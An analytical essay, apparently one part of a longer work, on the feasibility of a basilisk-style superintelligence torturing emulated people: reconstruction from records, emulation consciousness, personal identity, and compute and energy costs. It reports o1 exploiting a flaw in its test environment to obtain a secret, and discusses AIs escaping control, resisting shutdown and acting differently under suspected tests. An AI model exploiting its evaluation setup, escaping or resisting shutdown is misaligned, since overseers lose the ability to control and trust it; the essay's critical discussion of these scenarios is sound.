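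Neuroscientists disagree about whether structure alone is enough. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them and told them to assume that an animal's brain had survived in ideal condition. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that the brain could in theory yield an emulation with the original's memories. That rose to 62 percent if researchers had also recorded the brain's cells while the animal was alive. When asked whether at least some memories could be recovered, respondents tended to answer about 10 percent or about 75 percent, and the median was 41 percent. Fewer than one in eight of the people invited took part.

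It is also hard to preserve a brain in ideal condition. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, an essay from Nectome, a company that sells brain preservation, reports good results in pigs when the process starts within about twelve minutes of the heart stopping. Its author's best result with a human brain came from a 46-year-old man, about 90 minutes after his death. A neuroscientist who looked at images of that brain did not think anyone could trace the connections between the neurons. A superintelligence might recover more from damaged tissue than a neuroscientist can, but it could not reconstruct a brain that had been cremated.

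If Ruth's brain is gone, the AI still has her diary, her emails, some recordings and other people's memories of her. A language model trained on these could imitate her well. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to explain how imitation differs from emulation. A model trained on a diary learns what its author tended to write, but not what in her brain caused her to write it. If you asked the model about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, while an emulation would either have the memory or say that it didn't.

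A more ambitious method would be to search for Ruth among all possible human minds, keeping only those that would have written her diary and said everything in the recordings. A count of bits shows why this fails. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that a fairly simple model neuron takes up between 1 and 100 kilobytes of memory. At 1 kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, a brain with 86 billion neurons takes

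$$86 \times 10^{9} \times 8{,}000 \approx 7 \times 10^{14} \text{ bits}.$$

If all the candidates are equally likely, one bit of evidence halves their number. Suppose Ruth left a terabyte of records, and the AI learned something new about her brain from every bit. That would settle 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, or just over 1 percent of the total.

This count overstates the AI's task, because all human brains have a lot in common, and many of the details that differ probably have no effect on who somebody is. Suppose only one bit in a million matters for telling Ruth from other people, and her records determine 90 percent of those bits. About 70 million bits are still unknown, which leaves 2<sup>70,000,000</sup> candidates. That number has about 21 million digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

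All of these candidates would have written the same diary, but they differ in things Ruth never told anyone, such as whether she stole a coin from her grandmother when she was nine. The AI has no evidence left to test them against, and greater intelligence can't make up for that. Physical processes may never completely destroy information, but no probe can catch up with the light that left the grandmother's kitchen decades ago.

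A typical candidate might be close enough, because Ruth herself forgot things every day without becoming somebody else. It would probably share her opinions, her way of talking and the parts of her life that other people knew about. It would share her private life only by luck, and the AI couldn't check whether it did.

None of this protects people who are still alive when the AI arrives, because it could record their brain activity and then scan their brains instead of guessing.

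### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody has yet emulated a whole brain of any species to the standard the scenario needs. According to Schons, that standard requires at least a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and chemical signals such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The fly map is newer, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest so far by number of neurons.

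| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Largest detailed wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | the whole nervous system, in several worms | some basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | the brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections | feeding, grooming and some reflexes |
| Mouse | about 70 million | a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections | the responses of visual neurons |
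| Human | about 86 billion | a cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 16,000 cells, of which people have fully checked 104 neurons | nothing specific to one person |

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a fly's wiring map can do by itself. They turned a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons, kept the settings of an earlier published model, and connected the network to a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources hidden behind walls. It reached only 18 percent when the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which while keeping each neuron's number of connections, and 2 percent when they replayed the original simulated fly's leg commands with its senses switched off.

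A second study, *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026), rebuilt the experiment and found that the navigation came from a steering rule the original researchers had written by hand. The network contributed one number, for whether the smell was attractive or repellent. Shuffling the wiring presumably spoils that number, so the wiring does matter, but it contributes much less to the navigation than the 95 percent suggests.

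Muñoz Arias also ran maps of a male and a female fly in simulated bodies. Both simulated flies stuck out their mouthparts when they tasted sugar and resisted a push on the leg. Neither could walk on six legs or stay upright in the air without controllers that an engineer had added.

Some of these failures come from what the maps leave out. In a living fly, the neuron that triggers an escape jump works partly through an electrical connection, which the map doesn't show. In the model by Minnick and colleagues, the signal didn't get through until they added that connection by hand. An odour also activated 68 percent of the cells in the simulated fly's main centre for learning about smells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. Weakening one class of connection fixed this, and the simulated fly could then learn to associate a particular smell with avoidance. But neither study recovered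 anything the original fly had learned during its life, and an AI rebuilding Ruth would need to recover what she had learned.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports recordings of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse watching videos, and a map of the same piece of its brain made afterwards. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a model that learned from such recordings how the neurons respond to videos, and could then predict their responses to other kinds of image. But predicting a neuron's responses is easier than reproducing what causes them.

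Larger simulations exist, but they don't copy individuals. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports a model of the whole mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. Its builders used general databases of mouse cells and wiring, so the result is a generic mouse cortex. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. Schons explains that the team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. MRI can't show single neurons, so the model doesn't contain that author's memories.

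Progress could be fast. A 2023 report put the cost of mapping a mouse brain at billions of dollars, mostly to pay people to check the tracing. Schons now thinks that $100 million and five years would be enough, partly because AI can do much of the checking. The median neuroscientist surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues in 2024 expected a human emulation around 2125, but a superintelligence could presumably do it much sooner. We can therefore infer little from the current state of the field about what such an AI could do with an intact brain. The lack of evidence about people who left no brain behind is a more lasting obstacle.

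### Whether an emulation would feel anything

Many philosophers and scientists think that any system running the right computation has a mind, whether it is made of silicon chips or something else. On this view, called computational functionalism, an accurate emulation of Ruth in agony would really be in agony.

The philosopher David Chalmers has an argument for a view close to this one. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did, until your whole brain is silicon. Your behaviour never changes. If the silicon brain feels nothing, your experience must have disappeared somewhere along the way. It would be strange if replacing a single neuron had switched it off. But if it faded gradually, at some stage you would feel only a faint trace of pain and still sincerely believe and report that the pain was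 terrible. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the silicon brain would be conscious.

Someone who doubts the conclusion can question whether a chip could do everything a neuron does, including its chemistry. They can also accept that consciousness would fade. What you say and believe about your pain depends on how your neurons affect one another, so if consciousness depends on something else, your reports could stay the same while your consciousness changed.

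Integrated information theory is an example of this second view. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who proposed it in 2004, holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts act on one another. The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi), which is roughly how much the whole system determines about its own past and future states beyond what its parts would determine separately. A system in which signals travel only one way, with no loops, has a Φ of zero. Under the theory, two machines can therefore give the same answer to every question even if only one is conscious.

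Tononi and Christof Koch argue that an ordinary computer has almost no Φ, whatever program it runs, because of the way its transistors are connected. If they are right, an emulation of Ruth on such a machine would scream and beg without feeling anything. To make her suffer, an AI would have to build hardware whose physical connections resembled those of a brain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that, by the theory's measure, a large enough array of simple logic gates could be more conscious than a human without doing anything intelligent. Tononi accepted this, but many researchers consider it a reason to reject the theory.

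Other critics think consciousness needs biology. John Searle argued that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of a brain to produce a mind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that feelings are rooted in the work a body does to keep itself alive. An emulation has no body to keep alive, unless simulating one is enough. On these views, a torture simulation on a computer would hurt no one, and an AI that wanted to cause real suffering would have to grow living tissue.

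Some simulations do produce the real thing, as when a simulated calculator gives correct sums, so Searle's comparison doesn't settle the matter. The disagreement is about whether simulated pain would be real, like simulated arithmetic, or not, like simulated rain. So far no experiment can decide this, because an emulation would report pain either way.

Saad doubts that existing computers are the right kind to produce consciousness, but thinks a close enough emulation of the brain processes behind it would give us reason to believe the emulation was conscious. He also worries that people will run many large simulations containing conscious minds without believing that anyone inside is conscious. He puts the chance of this at about 40 percent if such simulations become feasible.

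This uncertainty is not very comforting, because the expected suffering is still enormous. Someone who thinks the computational view has a 50% chance of being right should expect half as much suffering from a given torture simulation as someone who is sure of it.

### Whether the copy would be Ruth

Suppose the AI has a good scan of Ruth's brain and the emulation is conscious. The emulation wakes up remembering Ruth's childhood and believing it is her. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the old one.

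Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known cases on this question. In one, a machine scans your body, destroys it and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. You might think of this as a fast way to travel. In another, a newer scanner leaves your body in place but damages your heart. While talking to your replica on a screen, you learn that you will die within days. Most people would not feel that they were about to survive on Mars, although the replica is no different from the one in the first case.

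In another case, surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different body, and both people wake up with your character and memories. (Parfit assumes, for the sake of argument, that either half could carry all of them.) If only one transplant had worked, you would have survived as that person. But you can't be both people, because then they would be the same person as each other, and they aren't, since one can be asleep while the other is out for a walk. Nothing favours one over the other, so it seems that you are neither.

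Yet Parfit thinks it would be absurd to regard this as being as bad as death. Each of the two people has everything that would have counted as survival if the other hadn't existed, and he asks, "How can a double success be a failure?" He concludes that what matters is psychological connection, meaning shared memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. This connection can hold between you and several people at once.

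If Parfit is right, Ruth has a reason to care what happens to her copy even if the copy isn't strictly her, and that reason doesn't get weaker if the AI makes a thousand copies. Of the serious views, this is the most favourable to the basilisk. Philosophers who think that a person is a living animal disagree, because the animal died in 2030 and whatever wakes up in 2060 is something else. So do those who believe in a soul that a scan can't capture. Parfit's view might also lead Ruth to worry less about her own future instead of more about her replica's, because he thought that ordinary survival contains nothing deeper than what replication provides.

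How the AI made the copy may also matter. A copy made from a scan remembers stealing the coin because Ruth stole it and her brain kept a record, whereas a candidate from the search has a memory that matches hers only by coincidence. Parfit was willing to accept any cause of the memory. Someone who thinks a memory has to come from the event by some reliable route will say that the AI has invented a person who resembles Ruth. Even on Parfit's view, the AI would have to find the right candidate, and the bit count suggests that it couldn't.

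A copy tortured for the popular version's "billions of subjective years" might not remain the same person. Speed may not be an obstacle, because Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than we do. But the psychological connections Parfit describes weaken over time. Ruth at 70 already had few of the memories and plans she had at seven, and after a million years of torture the copy would have hardly anything in common with her. The AI could prevent this by resetting the copy every evening, but then no copy would experience more than a day of torture. Shulman and Bostrom also think it may be possible to design minds that feel misery beyond anything humans can feel, but changing a copy that much would risk turning it into somebody else.

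### A character with your name

Tom Chivers's retelling has an answer to the sceptical question from West Coast Stat Views, why a tortured character based on you should terrify you. It is the premise that a perfect copy of your mind "would essentially be you", which makes the threat equivalent to bringing you back to life. The premise is defensible for a scan of a living or well-preserved brain, if Parfit is right about what matters. For people who left only words and pictures, the sceptic has the better of the argument. The AI would be tormenting somebody like them. (People who might already be the copy, like Elga's Dr. Evil, have a separate reason to worry.)

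If emulations can suffer at all, a tortured copy of Ruth would suffer whether or not she was really Ruth. Shulman and Bostrom argue that conscious digital minds could have interests that matter in their own right, as ours do, so torturing her would be terrible either way.

But concern for the copy doesn't support giving in to the threat. If Ruth cares about the copy because any conscious being's suffering matters, she has to care equally about everyone else the AI would torture. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the AI will exist, that it would torture copies of a million other people who refused to help, and that her donation would raise its chance of existing by one in a million. Donating would spare her own copy, which prevents a tenth of a victim on average, but it would also add an average of one victim from among the million others. She therefore shouldn't donate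 unless the AI would do enough good to make up for the added suffering.

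## What a torture simulation would cost in computing power and energy

Suppose the AI has a scan of Ruth's brain that is good enough to run. Running it would take computing power and electricity that the AI could use for something else. How much the AI would need depends mostly on how much arithmetic it takes to do what a brain does. AI Impacts (2015), a research group, lists published estimates from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations, such as additions) per second.

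### How much computing a brain needs

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which considers four ways to estimate the answer. He relies most on adding up the operations needed to model the brain's parts. A human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. If an average synapse passes on one signal a second, and each signal takes ten operations to model, the total is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Another method takes a part of the nervous system whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up the computing power needed for that job. The other two start from the brain's energy supply and from how much information its parts exchange.

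Carlsmith thinks 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed below 10 percent. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his figure of 10<sup>15</sup>, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10<sup>16</sup>, give or take a factor of ten.

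But matching a brain's abilities is a lower standard than copying a particular brain. In a 2008 roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power that copying would need. A model that treats whole groups of neurons as units needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and one that follows the firing of single neurons needs 10<sup>18</sup>. To follow the electrical activity inside each neuron, they divided the brain into 10<sup>15</sup> small compartments. Each compartment takes 1,000 operations per step and 10,000 steps a second, for a total of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per second. Adding the chemistry of metabolism raises the figure to 10<sup>25</sup>, and tracking single molecules raises it to 10<sup>43</sup>. According to AI Impacts, experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup>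 and 10<sup>25</sup> the most plausible levels for an emulation.

The estimates differ so much because nobody knows which details an emulation can leave out. The simplest common model of a neuron adds up incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold, which takes 5 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows electric currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1,200, and a realistic neuron may need thousands of compartments, each requiring as many operations. Simulating faster processes also requires shorter time steps, and therefore more operations.

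The highest figures don't mean that the brain itself computes that much. Water doesn't think, but tracking every molecule in a bucket of it would also take an enormous computer.

### One person for a billion years

In the popular version of the threat, the torture lasts "billions of subjective years". The plausible case that requires the least computation is simulating one person for one billion years at Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second.

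Current chips perform a little more than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for each kilowatt of power. NVIDIA, which designs most of the world's AI chips, describes a 100-megawatt data centre that performs 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, or 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> per kilowatt. In Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the figure for NVIDIA's older H100 chip is up to 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>. If we round down to 10<sup>15</sup>, the emulation draws one kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater. One subjective year then takes

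$$10^{15} \times 3.16 \times 10^{7} \approx 3 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

and 8.8 megawatt-hours of electricity. A billion years takes about 8,800 terawatt-hours. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.)

EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3 percent of the world's electricity. That implies a world total of about 31,500 terawatt-hours, so torturing one person would use more than a quarter of a year's supply. At $50 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $440 billion.

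If the AI could run the emulation a million times faster than a living brain, about the fastest that Shulman and Bostrom consider possible, a billion subjective years of torture would take a thousand years of real time. The emulation would use a gigawatt throughout, roughly the output of a large power station.

These figures assume that the chips do arithmetic all the time, and brain simulations rarely come close to that. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on most of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. It sustained 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, about 1 percent of the hardware's peak speed, because delivering signals between neurons takes little arithmetic but requires the processors to fetch data from all over the machine's memory. If Ruth's emulation used its chips this poorly, it might need up to 100 times the energy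 in the example.

Faster chips alone won't fix this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory speed has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips only 1.4-fold.

Feng and colleagues also used the simplest kind of neuron, with synapses that never change, so their simulated brain could not have formed lasting memories. A victim simulated this way would have no idea how long the torture had gone on. To make a billion years feel long, the AI would have to run a more detailed model that could learn, which would take more computing power.

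The roboticist Alan Winfield is more pessimistic about energy. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, he conjectures that simulating a creature in any depth always takes more energy than the creature uses. He estimates that simulating the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons takes about 2,000 times as much energy as the living worm. A person uses about 100 watts, so the same ratio would put Ruth's emulation at 200 kilowatts instead of one. But the ratio depends on the hardware. If the energy efficiency of leading chips kept improving by 40 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, the 200 kilowatts would fall to one in about 16 years.

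### Everyone alive

Simulating the torture of all 8.2 billion or so people alive today for a billion years each, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second per person, would take more than two billion years of the world's electricity. However, a superintelligence might not be limited to the Earth's power stations. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, which would supply the necessary energy in 11 minutes.

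The next table repeats both sums for the more detailed emulations, still with today's chips.

| What the computer models | FLOP per second, per person | One person for a billion years, in years of world electricity | Everyone alive for a billion years, in time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| enough to match a brain's abilities | 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.28 | 11 minutes |
| the firing of single neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | 280 | 8 days |
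| electrical activity inside neurons | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.8 million | 210 years |
| metabolism inside neurons | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 billion | 210,000 years |

The level of detail therefore determines whether an AI confined to the Earth could torture anybody for this long, and how many people it could emulate at all. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of 15 million H100s. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, so on paper these chips could run 15 million people at the lowest level of detail. If an emulation needs 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per second, they could run one.

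### The lowest possible energy cost

Today's chips are far from the limits of physics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information always gives off at least a certain amount of heat,

$$E = kT \ln 2,$$

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per degree. At room temperature this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. An ordinary chip erases many bits for each FLOP, because its circuits keep discarding intermediate results. If we assume 1,000 bits, the least energy a FLOP can take is 2.9 × 10<sup>−18</sup> joules, about 350,000 times less than in the example.

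At this limit, an emulation running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second would draw 3 milliwatts. Torturing one person for a billion years would take 25 gigawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in about a day. Doing the same to everyone alive would take two thousandths of a second of the Sun's output, or about seven months of its output if each emulation ran at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second.

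No one knows how to build such a computer, but energy use could in principle go even lower. The limit falls with temperature, so a computer at 3 degrees above absolute zero could use a hundredth as much energy as one at room temperature, not counting the cooling. The limit also applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which can run each step backwards, could avoid most erasure and use even less energy.

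Carlsmith uses the same limit to estimate how much the brain could be computing. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP per second than such limits suggest. The limit also counts against Winfield's conjecture. If 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is enough, it is physically possible for an emulation to use thousands of times less energy than the brain.

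### The surroundings

An emulation also needs something to see, hear and feel. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP per second. They call this a minuscule fraction of the total, which is right if emulating the brain takes 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second or more. If the brain takes only 10<sup>15</sup>, surroundings that took 500 trillion would add 50% to the computing needed for the brain.

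Most of this is for vision. One estimate in the roadmap is 500 to 1,000 trillion FLOP per second for images that look real, though the true figure is probably lower because the eye sees fine detail only at the centre of its view. Sound in a room two metres across takes up to 16 trillion, and balance takes almost nothing. The program would cause pain by activating the emulation's pain receptors whenever a simulated force or temperature became excessive. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that convincing surroundings might be necessary only for an emulation's long-term mental well-being. A torturer would not care about the victim's well-being and could leave the victim in a dark cell.

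In his 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom estimated that simulating all the thoughts and experiences in human history would take between 10<sup>33</sup> and 10<sup>36</sup> operations, assuming 100 billion people who lived for 50 years each. A computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, so it could finish in a millionth of a second. Those lives add up to five trillion years of experience, the same as torturing 5,000 people for a billion years each. Carrying out that popular threat against a town of more than 5,000 people would therefore take more computing than simulating everyone who ever lived.

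The astrophysicist Franco Vazza reached a very different conclusion in a 2025 paper arguing that we almost certainly don't live in a simulation. According to Lincoln Cannon's summary in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation* (2025), Vazza used the holographic principle, which limits how much information a region of space can contain, and Landauer's limit, which gives the energy needed to process that information. He compared the energy required with the energy available in the universe and found that even a low-resolution, real-time simulation would need more power than a black hole used as a computer could supply.

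Bostrom and Vazza disagree mainly about what the computer has to represent. Bostrom estimates the computation needed to simulate brains and assumes that the rest of the world needs little detail, while Vazza estimates what it would take to simulate the physical world around them. Cannon replies that a simulation only has to provide a consistent and convincing experience, so it could keep a rough statistical description of most things and fill in the details when somebody looks. Vazza considered this, but thought that correcting the computer's errors would still take too much energy. Cannon answers that reversible computing might reduce that energy use considerably.

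Cannon also argues that our own world proves that such worlds are possible, since something evidently has the energy to run it. This argument is weak because our world shows only that physics can produce such a world once, not that a computer inside it could produce another. His argument that a simulation could fill in details only when they are needed is more persuasive, although Winfield, who builds simulators, warns that each small gain in realism requires more resources than the one before.

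Vazza's limits hardly affect a torture simulation, because the AI decides what the victim can look at, and the victim doesn't have to believe that the surroundings are real. The limits would matter to an AI that wanted to fool a whole planet, including physicists with telescopes and particle detectors.

### Which shortcuts would work

An AI could also save computing power on the brain itself. Many programs update every neuron and synapse on a fixed schedule, typically 10,000 times a second. If a synapse receives one signal a second on average, nearly all of its updates are unnecessary. An event-driven program skips them by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues think this could reduce the total by a few orders of magnitude. Sandberg and Bostrom expected it to help less. A neuron with 10,000 synapses still receives about 10,000 signals a second, so the program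 has to update the neuron itself as often as before. The saving comes mostly from the synapses, but synapses account for most of the computing in simple models.

Simpler neuron models would also reduce the computing power needed. A model that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich published in 2003 takes 13 operations to simulate a millisecond of one neuron's activity, compared with 1,200 for the Hodgkin–Huxley model. By his own count, it also reproduces slightly more of the features of real neurons, but it might not preserve everything distinctive about Ruth's.

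Some shortcuts work only for invented people. Feng and colleagues developed a way to generate synapses from a random-number formula as needed instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index reduced the memory needed to about a fifth. Izhikevich had used the same method in 2005 to simulate 100 billion neurons on just 27 processors, although one second of activity took 50 days to simulate. But Ruth's synapses hold her memories and don't follow a formula, so the AI would have to store them all, and torturing her would take more memory than torturing an invented person.

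Faking the torture would save the most computing power and energy, and it would be enough for an AI that only wanted to frighten people. An AI that wanted real suffering would have to be more careful, because any shortcut might remove whatever makes the emulation conscious.

### Whether a low price is a reason

If torture could be this cheap, a superintelligence might seem likely to go ahead with it. Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight explains why a low price isn't enough. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he answers people who expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. The AI might build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that captures all of the Sun's light. To leave the Earth in daylight, it would have to leave a gap in the shell. The Earth has a radius R of 6,400 kilometres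 and is 150 million kilometres (d) from the Sun, so the gap would cost the AI

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4 \pi d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

of its income. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send a stranger $77 for something he has no interest in.

The reason is opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same resources. However rich the AI is, it could use the light from the gap for something it wants. Trade wouldn't save the Earth either, because the AI could probably do more with the sunlight than people could offer for it.

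The same reasoning applies to torture. Emulating everyone alive in real time would take 8.2 terawatts at one kilowatt per person, or about 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Arnault's wealth would be about a third of a cent. An AI with no interest in suffering would still have a better use for the energy, and it could run the same emulations as workers instead of victims. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things until his money ran out, he would do fewer than three billion things, so he would be very unlikely to do any particular thing. Random spending is therefore a poor reason to expect torture.

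An AI that cared about people would also need little power to keep them alive. A living person uses about 100 watts, so everyone together would need roughly 800 gigawatts, a tenth of what torturing their emulations would take on today's chips. These low power requirements make it easier for the AI to act on any motive it has, including a mild desire for revenge.

### Very small chances of a reward

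*Alignment by default*, a LessWrong post replying to Yudkowsky, suggests that a superintelligence might spare people because it suspected it was in a simulation built to test whether it would spare its creators. If it put the probability of this above 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, and passing the test was worth as much as everything it owned, leaving the gap would be a good bet. The post adds that evidence of being in the real world shouldn't reassure the AI, because a good test would include such evidence.

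Commenters objected that other small probabilities could outweigh this one. They suggested that surviving humans might build a rival AI, or that the simulation's makers might be testing how well the AI designs Dyson spheres or how efficiently it gets rid of humanity. The author answered that a test of mercy is easy to imagine, but hardly anyone would build a test to reward killing people. A commenter replied that people can invent a plausible story for almost any test, and that an AI inside a simulation would know nothing about the people running it.

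A believer in the basilisk could use the same kind of argument for torture. Let p be the probability that torturing people would bring the AI a reward, and q the probability that it would bring an equally large penalty. If the reward is worth R and the torture costs c, torture pays only if

$$(p - q)\,R > c.$$

Suppose R equals the AI's whole income and c is 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> of it. Torture is then worthwhile if p exceeds q by more than two in 100 trillion. No one can estimate probabilities that precisely, so in practice the decision depends on which is larger. It is probably q, because makers who wanted to know whether an AI was safe to release would be alarmed to see it torturing people, and so might other powerful AIs watching from outside. Somebody could set a test that rewarded cruelty, but it is harder to see why they would. If the AI has no idea whether p or q is larger, doing nothing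 saves the energy.

### An AI with limited aims

Yudkowsky's argument depends on at least one AI always wanting more energy. An AI with limited aims, such as running a city's trains on time, would have no better use for any leftover energy, so it would give up almost nothing by using that energy for torture. But it would have no reason to torture anyone unless doing so helped the trains. Limited aims make the world safer in this respect, because they give an AI few reasons to threaten people.

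An AI could also have a limited aim that was cruel. If it wanted to punish 1,000 people for a year each, it would need about 8.8 gigawatt-hours on today's chips, or about nine hours of output from a one-gigawatt power station. It could do this soon after it was built, long before it had a Dyson sphere, and it might then stop.

Yudkowsky doubts that easygoing AIs would remain the only kind. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. One kilowatt would be just enough to run a single emulation at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. He thinks that training an AI on increasingly hard problems makes it more tenacious. As evidence, he describes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing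 system, started the program itself and made it output the secret text the model was looking for. He adds that a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, if that was the easiest way to get its work done.

The o1 story is good evidence that training can produce persistence on a task, but a persistent AI can still stop when it has finished. Yudkowsky's point about competition is stronger, because a single AI that wanted more would be enough to use up the sunlight. This does little to support the basilisk, however, since the more an AI wants other things, the more reason it has not to waste energy on torture.

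### Why the cost never reaches zero

Growth can't make a superintelligence so rich that opportunity cost disappears. Magnus Vinding's *The future of growth* (2017) collects several calculations of how long present growth could last. In one of them, the physicist Tom Murphy assumes that energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold every century. At that rate, within about 400 years we would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, within 1,350 years all of the Sun's output, and within 2,500 years the output of every star in the galaxy. Fusion power wouldn't help for long, because after 1,400 years it would have to produce more energy than the Sun does.

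Computing power has limits too. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could never perform more than 10<sup>51</sup> operations a second. If computers kept doubling in speed every two years, they would reach that limit in about 250 years. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light would have to stop doubling its computing power within 600 years.

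The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar calculation for the economy as a whole, which doubles about every 15 years. At this rate, it would grow by a factor of 10<sup>200</sup> in 10,000 years. There are only about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms within a million light years, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10<sup>140</sup> people at today's standard of living. Even after 3,000 years, each atom would have to support the equivalent of one person.

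Vinding acknowledges that our physics could be wrong, but the true limits could then be lower as well as higher. As far as anyone knows, a superintelligence will eventually have a fixed, though enormous, supply of computing power and energy, and whatever it uses for torture will be unavailable for its other goals.

Before it reaches that point, the AI would give up even more by running torture simulations. Hanson expects the economy could soon start doubling about every 15 days instead of every 15 years. An AI that could invest its energy at that rate would turn one unit into about 20 million within a year, so by running an hour of torture at the start of the year, it would give up about 20 million hours of torture at the end. Even an AI whose final goal was to make people suffer would therefore have a reason to wait until growth slowed down, if it was patient.

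## The intelligence-explosion argument and how much of it the scenario needs

To torture emulations of everyone alive, an AI would need far more computing power than the world has now, and it would have to stop anyone from switching it off. The best-known account of how an AI could quickly become that powerful is the intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability in which each improvement helps produce the next. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". His best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

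### From a better machine to an explosion

Good's argument has four steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

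Step 1 is a definition, so the argument also assumes that somebody builds such a machine. Good expected one by 2000.

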